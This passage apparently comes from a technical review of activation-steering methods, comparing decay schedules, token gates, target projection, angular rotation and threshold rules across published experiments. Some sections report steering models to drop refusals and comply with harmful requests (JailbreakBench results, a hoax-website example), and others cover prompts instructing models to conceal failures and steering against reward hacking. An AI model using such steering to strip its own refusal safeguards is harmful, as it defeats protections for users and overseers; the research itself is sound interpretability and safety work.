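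Zhu and Zhu also tried decaying the steering coefficient in OLMo 3 7B, both linearly and exponentially (αₜ = α e^(−t/128)). They added two rules that adapt to the text, DAS and ACT. DAS measures how much strong steering would change the model's next-token probabilities and uses that difference as the coefficient, up to a cap. ACT steers harder when a classifier detects less of the target concept.

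Several of these rules gave more control than a short prefix on some tasks, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. The exponential schedule decays much more slowly than Xie's. Over 512 tokens it adds as much in total as 126 tokens at full strength, so it doesn't test the rapid decay that worked for Xie. For the adaptive rules, Zhu and Zhu kept constants from the original methods, such as a cap of 2 for DAS. The right values could well differ in a model with larger or smaller norms.

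### Steering tokens at random

Experimenters can best separate the effect of the norms from the effect of the number of edits by picking tokens at random. A random half of the tokens has, on average, the same mix of norms as the whole, so a change in the result must come from the number of edits.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They tried to make toxic text less toxic and neutral text more fearful or sad, in continuations of up to 128 tokens. They chose the coefficient for steering every token and kept it the same when they lowered p. In Llama, steering half the tokens achieved more than 95% of the full reduction in toxicity. Fear and sadness needed steering at about 70% of the tokens to reach more than 75% of the full effect.

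They compared the random gate with steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start. One coin flip decided whether a text received the whole block or nothing. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Gate | Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
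| Random, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 tokens, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random, p = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 11% of tokens gives nearly half the toxicity reduction that steering 87% does, but only a twentieth of the increase in fear. Similarly, extending the block from 32 to 64 tokens leaves toxicity unchanged but almost doubles the increase in fear. Toxicity seems to depend largely on how the continuation starts, while fear depends on continued steering. Zhu and Zhu's tasks may have favoured short prefixes partly because refusal, like toxicity, depends largely on the opening.

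In these rows, steering the opening block does at least as well as steering random tokens when the number of edits is about equal, although most of the differences are about the size of the reported standard deviations. At lower p, the blocks look worse on toxicity because the average includes texts that received no steering, which are about half of the texts at p = 0.5.

Perplexity and repetition both rose steadily as Eshraghi and colleagues steered more tokens. When they retuned the coefficient for each p on the fear task, the best value rose as p fell. They describe frequency and strength as partly interchangeable. An α tuned for steering every token will probably be too weak for steering only a few positions, so experimenters who restrict steering this way should search for α again.

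### Choosing tokens as the text develops

A gate that picks tokens at random steers some that don't need it. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) had several gates steer the same fixed share of tokens, with the same direction, layer and strength. The choices made by their main gate, CLABS, depend on the text so far.

Let zₜ be the component of token t's activation along the desired direction, in standard deviations from its typical value, and let z* be the target. The gate computes the shortfall eₜ and a running average ēₜ of recent shortfalls, then steers with probability pₜ:

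eₜ = z* − zₜ

ēₜ = (1 − ρ) ēₜ₋₁ + ρ eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + A eₜ + B ēₜ, kept between 0 and 1

Here ρ sets how quickly earlier tokens lose weight in the average, and p₀ is tuned to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ = 0.3, A = 0.1, B = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. A token one standard deviation short of the target is steered with probability 0.42 if the preceding text was on target, and 0.60 if the text has long been short by the same amount.

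To analyse the feedback, the paper assumes a simple linear response:

zₜ₊₁ = φ zₜ + (1 − φ) z₀ + g mₜ + noise

where z₀ is the unsteered level, mₜ is 1 if the gate steers token t and 0 otherwise, g is the immediate effect on the next token, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current level that carries over. In this model the loop is stable if gA is at most φ and gB stays below a limit that is higher for a longer memory. The feedback term B reduces the gap between the text and the target but never closes it completely.

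The same equation describes how the effect of ordinary steering, which adds the vector at every token, would build up along an answer. After one token, z has risen by g, and its total rise approaches g/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.8, that total is five times the initial rise, and z reaches 89% of it within ten tokens. When the vector is added at a single layer, this build-up has to come from the words the model writes. The effect could therefore grow early in an answer even if all norms were equal.

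At the smallest budgets, CLABS and a simpler gate that steers tokens below a projection threshold shifted behaviour two to three times as much as random selection did. With about half the tokens, CLABS reached 89–92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. The paper also applied the toxicity-reducing vector to Gemma 2 2B while it answered ordinary instructions, and had two language models compare the answers with unsteered ones:

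| Gate | Share steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 23.0 | – | – |
| Random | 50% | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Random | 80% | 39.9 | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| CLABS | 80% | 26.5 | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Every token | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

At a budget of 80%, random steering does nearly as much damage as steering every token, while CLABS stays close to the unsteered model's perplexity. Both methods make about the same number of edits, so most of the damage seems to come from steering tokens that are already well aligned. The threshold gate has a perplexity of 27.8 at this budget, so memory of earlier tokens helps only a little here.

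The experiment varies timing and holds strength constant, but norms could still affect which tokens are selected. The projection equals the norm times the concept score, so if two tokens have the same positive score, the gate is less likely to select the one with the larger norm. Eshraghi and colleagues do not compare the norms of the tokens each gate selects. If these norms vary as little as those of generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models, the effect should be small.

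### A prompt as a coefficient that changes with each token

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, and the change need not be the same at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured these changes. They had a model write an answer with an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model again without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the vector that the instruction effectively added at each token.

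This vector was long at sentence markers and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and short at many other tokens. This pattern fits the tense study, in which steering worked when applied just before the model chose a verb. It also fits Vitenko's success with steering only at paragraph breaks, where the model was about to express doubt or carry on.

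If a prompt works this way, a vector with the same effect at every position is a poor imitation of it. To test this, Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small function to choose the coefficient from the activation itself:

h' = h + α λ(h) s, where λ(h) = max(0, ⟨w, h⟩ + b)

They learned w, b and the steering vector s together, either by matching the activations that the instruction produced or by making the instructed answer more probable. The constant version learns only s. This table shows how strongly answers expressed evil, sycophantic or hallucinating traits, averaged over the three, with α set so that a judge rated coherence at 80 out of 100. All four versions learned to match activations:

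| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Constant, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Token-specific, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

The token-specific coefficient adds 10 to 12 points when steering at one layer, but makes almost no difference at this level of coherence when steering at all layers. This is perhaps because the model itself can turn an even addition at one layer into an uneven one at later layers. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama 3.2 3B with a constant vector at layer 16, the changes at layer 26 had begun to vary across tokens in the same pattern as changes caused by a prompt.

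Other tests gave mixed results. On instructions about format, the token-specific coefficient at one layer raised compliance to between 55% and 66% in four models. The constant one reached only 11% to 19%, little better than no steering in three of them. Both used α = 1, which was not tuned. On AxBench, a benchmark that steers towards 500 concepts and scores the results from 0 to 2, the better single-layer methods scored about the same in Gemma 2 9B, with 0.903 for constant and 0.900 for token-specific steering. In the 2B model, token-specific steering scored 0.618 and constant steering 0.504.

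Heyman and Vandeputte also compared steering both the question and the answer with steering the answer alone, and found no substantial difference. Steering the prompt, despite its uneven norms, therefore did little harm or good in this setting. This suggests that most of the useful steering happens during the answer.

Their measurements do not fully separate the effect of norms from the effect of timing, because the per-token changes are absolute lengths. If a period has twice the norm of its neighbours, an instruction could add a vector twice as long there and still rotate every token's activation by the same angle. The learned coefficient could also scale with the norm. With b = 0, λ(h) doubles when h doubles, so the rule becomes proportional addition with a κ that depends on the activation's direction.

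Differences in norm probably explain only a small part of the pattern, since norms vary little between generated tokens in most of the instruction-tuned models measured. Dividing each change by the token's own norm would show whether this is true. If the peaks at branching points remained, adding the vector in proportion to each token's norm would correct for the differences in norm but still steer many tokens that a prompt barely changes.

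## Setting the component along the direction to a target value

Scaling the vector or restricting its positions controls what the experimenter adds, but a token's final component along the steering direction still depends on its initial one. The experimenter can instead choose a target for each token and compute the coefficient needed to reach it. The target can be a length along the steering direction or an angle to it, but only the angle corrects for differences in norm between tokens.

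### Fixing the length along the direction

Let p = ⟨h, s⟩ be the component of the activation along s, which equals rc. Target projection moves this component to a chosen value t:

h' = h + (t − p)s

Three tokens of norm 40 with starting scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 have components of −8, 0 and 8 along the direction. With a target of t = 8, the rule adds 16 to the first, 8 to the second and nothing to the third. All three end with a score of 0.20, whereas fixed addition with α = 8 left them at 0, 0.20 and 0.38.

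The part of the activation perpendicular to s stays as it was. If its length is q, the score after steering is

γ = t / √(t² + q²)

With t = 8, a token whose perpendicular part has length 10 ends with a cosine similarity of 0.62 to the direction, and one whose perpendicular part has length 40 ends with 0.20. Fixed addition of a vector of length 8 gives the same values if both tokens start with no component along the direction. Target projection therefore removes differences in the starting component but not the effect of differences in norm.

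For generated tokens, setting the component may be more useful than correcting for differences in norm, since these tokens' norms vary little in most of the instruction-tuned models measured.

The rule also responds to drift, because it adds less to a token that already has a large component along the concept's direction. It subtracts when the component exceeds the target. With a target of 8, a token with a component of 12 loses 4, even though the larger value may have been appropriate for that word.

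### Zero and other reference points

Setting t = 0 removes the component altogether:

h' = h − ps

Setting the component to zero is called directional ablation, which *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) credits to Arditi and colleagues. Zero is the only target for which the token's norm doesn't matter, because a token with no component along s has a score of 0 whatever its norm.

However, a component of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If activations on ordinary text have a component of −5 along a refusal direction, ablation moves them 5 units towards refusal. Vu and Nguyen found that activations for harmful and harmless requests point in opposite directions along the refusal axis, and they object that ablation ignores the meaning of negative components.

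Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, avoid this problem by measuring the component from a neutral point. They use the average activation over prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. Their rule removes whatever component the token has relative to that point and then adds λk along s, where k is the component that corresponds to full refusal. In the notation used here, this is target projection with

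t = t₀ + λk

where t₀ is the component of the neutral point. The experimenter sets λ between −1 (compliance) and 1 (refusal), and the rule applies to every token of the prompt and the answer.

On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, λ = −1 lowered the average probability of refusal in eight models from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. On harmless instructions, λ = 1 raised it from at most 0.03 to 0.47–1.00. At λ = 0, the probability was around 0.5. This meaningful midpoint makes λ more practical than a raw coefficient, but t is still an absolute length and turns long activations less than short ones.

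An earlier rule by Cyberey and colleagues, designed to reduce gender bias, does scale the vector by the token's own component. It subtracts λ times that component, so a token that starts at p relative to the neutral point ends at (1 − λ)p. If the neutral point is at zero, the coefficient is −λrc, which grows with the norm, and the final score depends only on c and λ. At λ = 0.5, a token that starts with a score of 0.2 ends at 0.1 whether its norm is 10 or 560. The rule leaves a neutral token unchanged, so it can't push neutral prompts towards refusal. Cyberey and Evans replaced it because they wanted to steer in both directions.

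### Setting the target from examples

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) set the target to the average component along s at the last token of prompts that contain an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. During generation, the coefficient at each token is this average minus the token's own component. They steer at a single layer, and they steer at all positions partly because models tend to drift away from instructions as an answer gets longer.

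The experiments tested format instructions on 163 prompts with Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. When the prompt did not state the instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt did state it, the unsteered models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering noticeably helped two of the four. These results show that setting the component to a target value works, but not that it works better than a constant coefficient.

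The rule takes its target value from one kind of token and applies it to every token. The last prompt token of an instructed request may have a large component because the model is about to choose a format, but that reason doesn't apply to a word in the middle of a sentence. Heyman and Vandeputte object to this family of rules because a prompt doesn't affect all tokens equally.

Reaching the target value doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, includes a steering test on Qwen3 32B. It measured how far the model's activations had moved along the Assistant Axis, a direction associated with its trained assistant persona, and added a vector at one layer to close that gap, using four doses from zero to one and a half times the gap. The component moved smoothly back towards its usual value as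 the dose increased, but the behaviour score from a judge model did not show a matching recovery, even though the component and the behaviour had originally changed together.

### Fixing the angle

A target angle removes the influence of the norm as well. The experimenter chooses the final concept score γ, and the coefficient follows from the same right triangle as before. After steering, the activation has a component rc + α along s and a perpendicular part of length r√(1 − c²). For the cosine to equal γ, the ratio of the two must be

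(rc + α) / (r√(1 − c²)) = γ / √(1 − γ²)

Solving for α gives

α = r (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For γ = 0.3, the factor γ/√(1 − γ²) is 0.314. A token that starts at c = 0 therefore needs α = 3.1 if its norm is 10 and 12.6 if its norm is 40. The table compares these coefficients with those of target projection:

| Norm r | Score before, c | Added for t = 8 | Score after | Added for γ = 0.3 | Score after |
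|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 16 | 0.20 | 20.3 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0 | 8 | 0.20 | 12.6 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| 560 | 0 | 8 | 0.014 | 176 | 0.30 |

The expression in brackets depends only on c and γ, so this is proportional addition with a κ that adjusts to the token's starting score. It also shares the main risk of proportional addition. At γ = 0.3, it would turn the first token of a Llama-3.2-3B prompt, whose norm is about 593, by about 17° if the token started at right angles to s. Target projection with t = 8 would turn it by less than 1°.

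The required coefficient grows quickly as the target approaches 1. For a token at c = 0, a target of 0.7 requires adding a vector about as long as the activation, 0.9 requires one twice as long, and 0.99 requires one seven times as long. A target close to 1 therefore erases most of the differences between tokens, as a huge fixed coefficient does, but at every token at once.

### Keeping the norm while setting the angle

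Adding this coefficient changes the activation's length. A token that starts at c = 0 becomes 5% longer at γ = 0.3 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7, and a token that starts above the target becomes shorter. Aparin and Gaintseva also define a version that keeps the norm:

h' = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where v is again the unit vector perpendicular to s in the activation's own plane. They show that adding the target-angle coefficient and then restoring the norm gives exactly this result. As with fixed addition, restoring the norm leaves the next layer's normalized input unchanged.

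They call this formula Spherical Steering, after the method in *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026), but the original works a little differently. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), a study of steering towards human values, the original method compares how close the activation is to the steering direction s and to its opposite. It rotates the activation towards s only when the opposite is sufficiently favoured, and a strength setting controls how far. Tokens that already point towards s don't change, so the method does not bring every token to the same score.

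Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen's own method, also sets an angle, but inside one fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the feature direction s. The other comes from the main way in which that direction varies between layers. Let P be the part of the activation that lies in this plane, and let b be the plane's second axis, perpendicular to s. The rule is

h' = h − P + ‖P‖ (cos θ s + sin θ b)

Rotating an activation within a plane that contains the concept direction s sets the angle between s and the activation's in-plane part, P, to θ. The part outside the plane and the activation's norm, r, don't change, and the concept score becomes (‖P‖/r) cos θ. Scaling the activation doesn't affect this score, but two tokens at the same θ can still have different scores because ‖P‖/r can differ between them. For example, if ‖P‖/r is 0.30 for one token and 0.10 for another, turning both in-plane parts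 fully towards s gives scores of 0.30 and 0.10, which are the highest scores any θ can give those tokens.

Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation after every normalization step, where the activations of all tokens have about the same length. They tested angles around the full circle in steps of 10°, and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused at 20° and complied at 200°. Rotating every token made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent over a wide range of angles. A variant that rotates only tokens with a positive component along s kept the perplexity of the outputs lower and steadier.

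Many directions lie at the same angle to s, much as many places on a globe share a latitude. The norm-preserving formula picks the one nearest to the original activation. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that the nearest direction needn't be the least harmful, because changes along some directions disturb many other features. Their method, COAST, looks for the unit vector x that minimizes

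(x − u)ᵀ Σ (x − u), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and ⟨x, s⟩ = γ

where u is the activation scaled to length 1. The matrix Σ, estimated from activations on ordinary text, assigns a high cost to directions along which activations are often large. COAST starts from the nearest direction, moves along the "latitude" in small steps that reduce the cost, and then restores the norm. If all directions cost the same, the nearest one is already the answer.

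The extra optimization brought little. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and averaged the results over many strengths. COAST's success rate differed from that of the simple rotation by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points, and accuracy on general benchmarks by at most 0.3 points in either direction. They report much larger gains over fixed addition and Angular Steering, up to 20 points of accuracy and 30 points of steering success respectively. Because the simple rotation does nearly as well as COAST, most of those gains probably come from rotating each activation towards s in its own plane and not from the cost matrix. (In these experiments they also scaled the target by the token's starting score, so tokens did not all finish at the same angle.)

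They support the cost measure by reporting that its correlation with accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. However, the points they compared came from different steering strengths. Stronger steering moves activations further and does more damage, so almost any measure of distance might correlate this well.

### Leaving some tokens alone

Setting every token's component to the same value also changes tokens that need no correction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instead changes only tokens on one side of a threshold τ. A cap lowers the component p to τ when p is above τ, and a floor raises p to τ when p is below τ. The paper uses caps to limit unwanted content in a model's reasoning, and floors to add references to the model spec, a document describing how the model should behave, to reasoning that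 otherwise had none.

If steering applies only to tokens whose component is below a floor, a token's norm affects whether it is steered. With a floor of 8, a token of norm 10 and score 0.5 has a component of 5, so it is steered. A token of norm 40 and score 0.25 has a component of 10, so it is not, although it points less clearly along s. A floor of 0.3 on the concept score would instead steer only the second token. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor on the score to pull steered activations back towards a direction for coherent English. It sets the floor midway between the tails of the scores recorded when the model describes a concept and when it acts the concept out.

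Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of thresholds in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts that told the model to conceal its own failures or to be dismissive of people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. For each trait, they trained a linear classifier on 50 scenarios to separate good replies from bad ones. The classifier supplies both the steering direction and a boundary m, the component along that direction at which the classification switches from "bad" to "good".

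Their two rules leave every token with p ≥ m unchanged. Below the boundary, Steer-to-Target-Projection sets the component to

t = p̄₊ + aσ₊

where p̄₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the component over good replies and a is the strength setting. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection instead moves the component to

p' = p + 2a(m − p)

At a = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary, and at larger values the token overshoots its mirror image. Invented values of m = 0, p̄₊ = 2 and σ₊ = 0.5 show how different the rules are at settings that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty:

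| Component before | Target rule, a = 36 | Mirror rule, a = 1 | Mirror rule, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| −0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The target rule moves a token just below the boundary to the same value as one far below it, but leaves a token just above the boundary unchanged. The mirror rule has no such jump, but at a = 4 it reverses the order of the tokens it moves, so the one that started furthest on the wrong side ends furthest on the right side. A target 36 standard deviations above the mean is less extreme than it sounds, because σ₊ is computed from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. The target is still far outside the range of those averages.

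### How well the thresholds worked

A judge model scored the trait and, separately, the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model with a good prompt. These are the trait scores when they steered all tokens, with coherence in brackets:

| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
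|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 (95) | 81 (94) | 94 (95) | 83 (95) |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 (94) | 25 (88) | 31 (94) | 20 (91) |
| Fixed addition | 75 (89) | 78 (87) | 80 (93) | 71 (95) |
| Target rule | 77 (87) | 75 (91) | 66 (92) | 77 (95) |
| Mirror rule | 62 (89) | 71 (95) | 54 (93) | 78 (95) |

Fixed addition performed well in this comparison. It restored honesty in Qwen far better than either threshold rule and roughly tied with the target rule in Llama. Compassion in Qwen was the only case where both threshold rules beat it. On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, the three methods scored similarly. They raised Llama's score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with the target rule highest, and Qwen's from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%.

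The scores depended much more on which tokens they steered than on which rule they used. When they steered only the reply, Llama's honesty scores fell to 38 with fixed addition and 42 with either threshold rule. The pattern was the same for Qwen. Heyman and Vandeputte had found that steering the question too made little difference, but their prompts did not work against the steering. In this test, the prompt contains the instruction to deceive, and steering those tokens probably weakens it before the model starts to write.

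The advantage of the thresholds lies in what happens to unrelated abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unsteered Llama scores 82.2%. Under steering, its scores were:

| Method | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target rule | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror rule | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The target rule's loss of 16 points under honesty steering is the worst result in the table. Herbster and colleagues traced it to the classifier's boundary. The classifier had learned only to tell honest replies from dishonest ones, and in Llama the tokens of neutral text, such as exam questions, fell around or below the boundary. The target rule moved many of these tokens all the way to the distant target, while the mirror rule moved those near the boundary only slightly and lost 3 points. In Qwen, the target rule lost no more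 than 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the failure depends on where a model places neutral text. Running ordinary text through the model and counting how many tokens fall below m would reveal the problem before any steering.

If neutral tokens lie above the boundary, a threshold rule leaves them alone, so a good MMLU score mostly shows that the rule was inactive. That inactivity is valuable in a safeguard that runs all the time, but the score gives little evidence of how much damage the rule does while it is steering.

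This advantage was very large on a third trait, toxicity, which was not used to develop the rules. All three methods restored most of Llama's politeness. On AlpacaEval, which compares steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, the threshold rules won between 44% and 53% of comparisons across their range of strengths, where 50% means no loss. Fixed addition won 37% at its weakest setting and 6% at the setting that best restored politeness.

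### Repetition over several turns

Herbster and colleagues tested the three methods over multi-turn conversations while steering was active. A second copy of the model played the user, for 5 turns in 20 honesty scenarios and for 10 turns in 40 conversations about emotional distress. The assistant kept its malicious prompt throughout. In Llama, all three methods kept the trait high until the end, so fixed addition showed no sign of wearing off.

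In the honesty scenarios, the model repeated itself between turns most under fixed addition, less under the target rule, and least under the mirror rule, where repetition stayed close to that of the unsteered model with an honest prompt. In the longer conversations about distress, coherence declined under fixed addition but held steady under both threshold rules. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under fixed addition, rose less under the target rule, and stayed flat under the mirror rule.

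It isn't clear which property of the threshold rules prevents the repetition. They edit fewer tokens, edit only those on the wrong side of the boundary, and vary the size of the push from token to token. The number of edits may well matter a great deal. With compassion steering in Qwen, the average component over the first 50 tokens of a reply stayed near that of ordinary compassionate replies, although the target rule would have set the component of any token it edited many standard deviations higher. Most reply tokens must therefore have been above the boundary already, perhaps because steering the prompt had put them there.

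Uneven norms probably don't explain the difference, since neither threshold rule corrects for them in general. Steering the same share of tokens, chosen at random, with a fixed vector would show how much of the benefit comes from editing fewer tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues did this in shorter texts.

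## Head-to-head tests of the corrections

Herbster and colleagues tuned each method separately, so their methods moved activations by different amounts. A method that moves activations less usually does less damage, however it distributes the change over the tokens. A fair comparison therefore has to make the methods equally strong first. Their raw settings can't be used for this, because one is a length, another an angle and another a cosine. Settings are not comparable even within one method, since Gao and colleagues could raise the same factor to 80 at the last prompt token of Llama 2 but only to 3 at all tokens.

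### Matching the average score

Aparin and Gaintseva matched methods on the concept score they reach. They tested six:

| Method | Same at every token | Norm after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | Length added | Changes |
| Fixed addition, norm restored | Length added | Preserved |
| Fixed-angle step | Angle turned | Preserved |
| Target angle, norm free | Final score | Changes |
| Target angle, norm preserved | Final score | Preserved |
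| Target angle, norm scaled | Final score | Multiplied by β |

For the target-angle methods, they set the score γ to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For the other methods, they searched for the coefficient or angle that gave the same average score. If every token started at right angles to the steering direction, an average score of 0.5 would require a coefficient of 0.58 times the norm, or a step of 30°.

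The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, always steered at one layer, 75% of the way up the model. The goals were truthful answers (TruthfulQA), positive sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and non-toxic text (CivilComments). Truthfulness was scored with multiple-choice questions, and the other goals were scored on 128-token continuations. Damage was measured with 300 MMLU questions and the perplexity ratio, which is the steered model's perplexity divided by the unsteered model's on 200 Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens.

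The methods may not stay fully matched in the damage tests. A coefficient that gives an average score of 0.5 on film reviews could give 0.4 or 0.6 on Wikipedia if norms or starting scores differ there, whereas a target-angle method reaches 0.5 on any text.

### Does the norm carry the concept?

Matching on a cosine makes sense only if models represent these concepts by direction. The classifiers described earlier support this in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Scaling activations to length 1 never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and a classifier given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%. Gemma 2 9B is the most informative case because the norm of its last prompt token varies so much, and its norm-only classifier still scored just 47% to 52%.

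Gemma's classifiers were weak in general, though. With full activations, they detected truthfulness only 57.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If steering Gemma towards truthfulness works poorly, the cause could therefore be a poor direction, whichever method is used.

### How evenly the methods steer

With a matched average, the scores of individual tokens still vary widely under fixed addition (with or without restoring the norm) and under the fixed-angle step. They hardly vary under the target-angle methods, which solve for the score at each token.

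Differences in norm may not be the main cause of the spread. Suppose fixed addition raises a typical token's cosine similarity with the steering vector from 0 to 0.50. A token with a norm 12.5% above or below average would end at 0.46 or 0.55. That difference in norm is one standard deviation for generated tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A token with an average norm that starts at −0.1 or 0.1 would end at 0.43 or 0.56, a slightly larger spread. Proportional addition, which Aparin and Gaintseva did not test, would remove only the variation due to norms.

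Restoring the norm after fixed addition had little effect on the intended behaviour or perplexity, as expected when the next layer's input stays the same. The fixed-angle step performed similarly to fixed addition at moderate targets but raised perplexity much more at high ones. The fixed-angle step also preserves the norm, so preserving the norm can't be what keeps a model stable.

### Letting the norm grow

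Between the two target-angle methods, the norm made a large difference at high targets. The version that lets the norm grow had much lower perplexity and kept more MMLU accuracy. The two versions point every activation in the same direction, and the growing one is longer by a factor of

β = √((1 − c²) / (1 − γ²))

where c is the starting score. For c = 0 and γ = 0.5, this is 1.15.

To isolate the effect, Aparin and Gaintseva fixed the angle and multiplied the norm by a chosen β. The table gives perplexity ratios, and the average gain on the four tasks in percentage points:

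| Target γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, a norm 1.2 times the original lowers perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and it gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs counted. (The stated design of seven models, four datasets and two folds would give 56 runs.) But perplexity only falls from 152 times its normal value to 84 times, and a model is useless at either level. These figures are averages, and the models differ widely. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio fell from 453 to 282.

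The sensible range of γ is much lower. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds less than a point to the task gain at β = 1 but multiplies perplexity by almost five. At γ = 0.3, scaling the norm by 1.2 improves perplexity by only about 1%, so norm scaling probably matters little at useful steering strengths.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity, so the concept leaves more room for everything else. This is hard to reconcile with normalization. Multiplying every token's activation by 1.2 leaves the next layer's normalized input, and therefore its output, unchanged. That output is then about a sixth smaller relative to the steered activation.

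A simpler explanation is that strong steering gives the later layers inputs unlike any in training, which makes their outputs harmful. An activation with a larger norm dilutes those outputs. At γ = 0.1, the inputs are nearly normal and the outputs are still useful, so diluting them should hurt a little, and perplexity does rise slightly, from 1.10 to 1.12. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

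Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotated a single activation, at the last prompt token, fully onto a new direction with two layers left to run, and kept its norm. They built a separate direction for each question from activations the model had produced while reasoning about it step by step. The rotation raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers from 46% to 85%, so even a complete change of direction at an unchanged norm need not do harm. The last layers probably received a fairly familiar input, because the direction came from the model's own activations on the same question. But with only two layers left, there was also little later output that could have done damage.

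The nearest direction at a given angle also worked well. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the score fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11°), which raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average and by 32% to 43% along the directions in which activations vary most. They tried only a handful of alternatives, so the result doesn't rule out a better direction of the kind COAST searches for, but it agrees with COAST's small gains over simple rotation.

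### Did the tests steer the first token?

Aparin and Gaintseva probably replaced the first token's activation too in the Wikipedia and MMLU tests, because they describe one intervention that replaces the activation at every token position and mention no exception for the first. What follows is inferred from that description, and they did not measure it.

Of the fixed-strength methods, only the fixed-angle step turns an attention sink by the full angle. For example, using norms measured in Llama-3.2-3B, suppose a typical token and the first token, which is an attention sink, both start at right angles to the steering direction. If each method is set to bring the typical token to a score of 0.7, fixed addition turns the first token by 4° and the fixed-angle step turns it by 44°.

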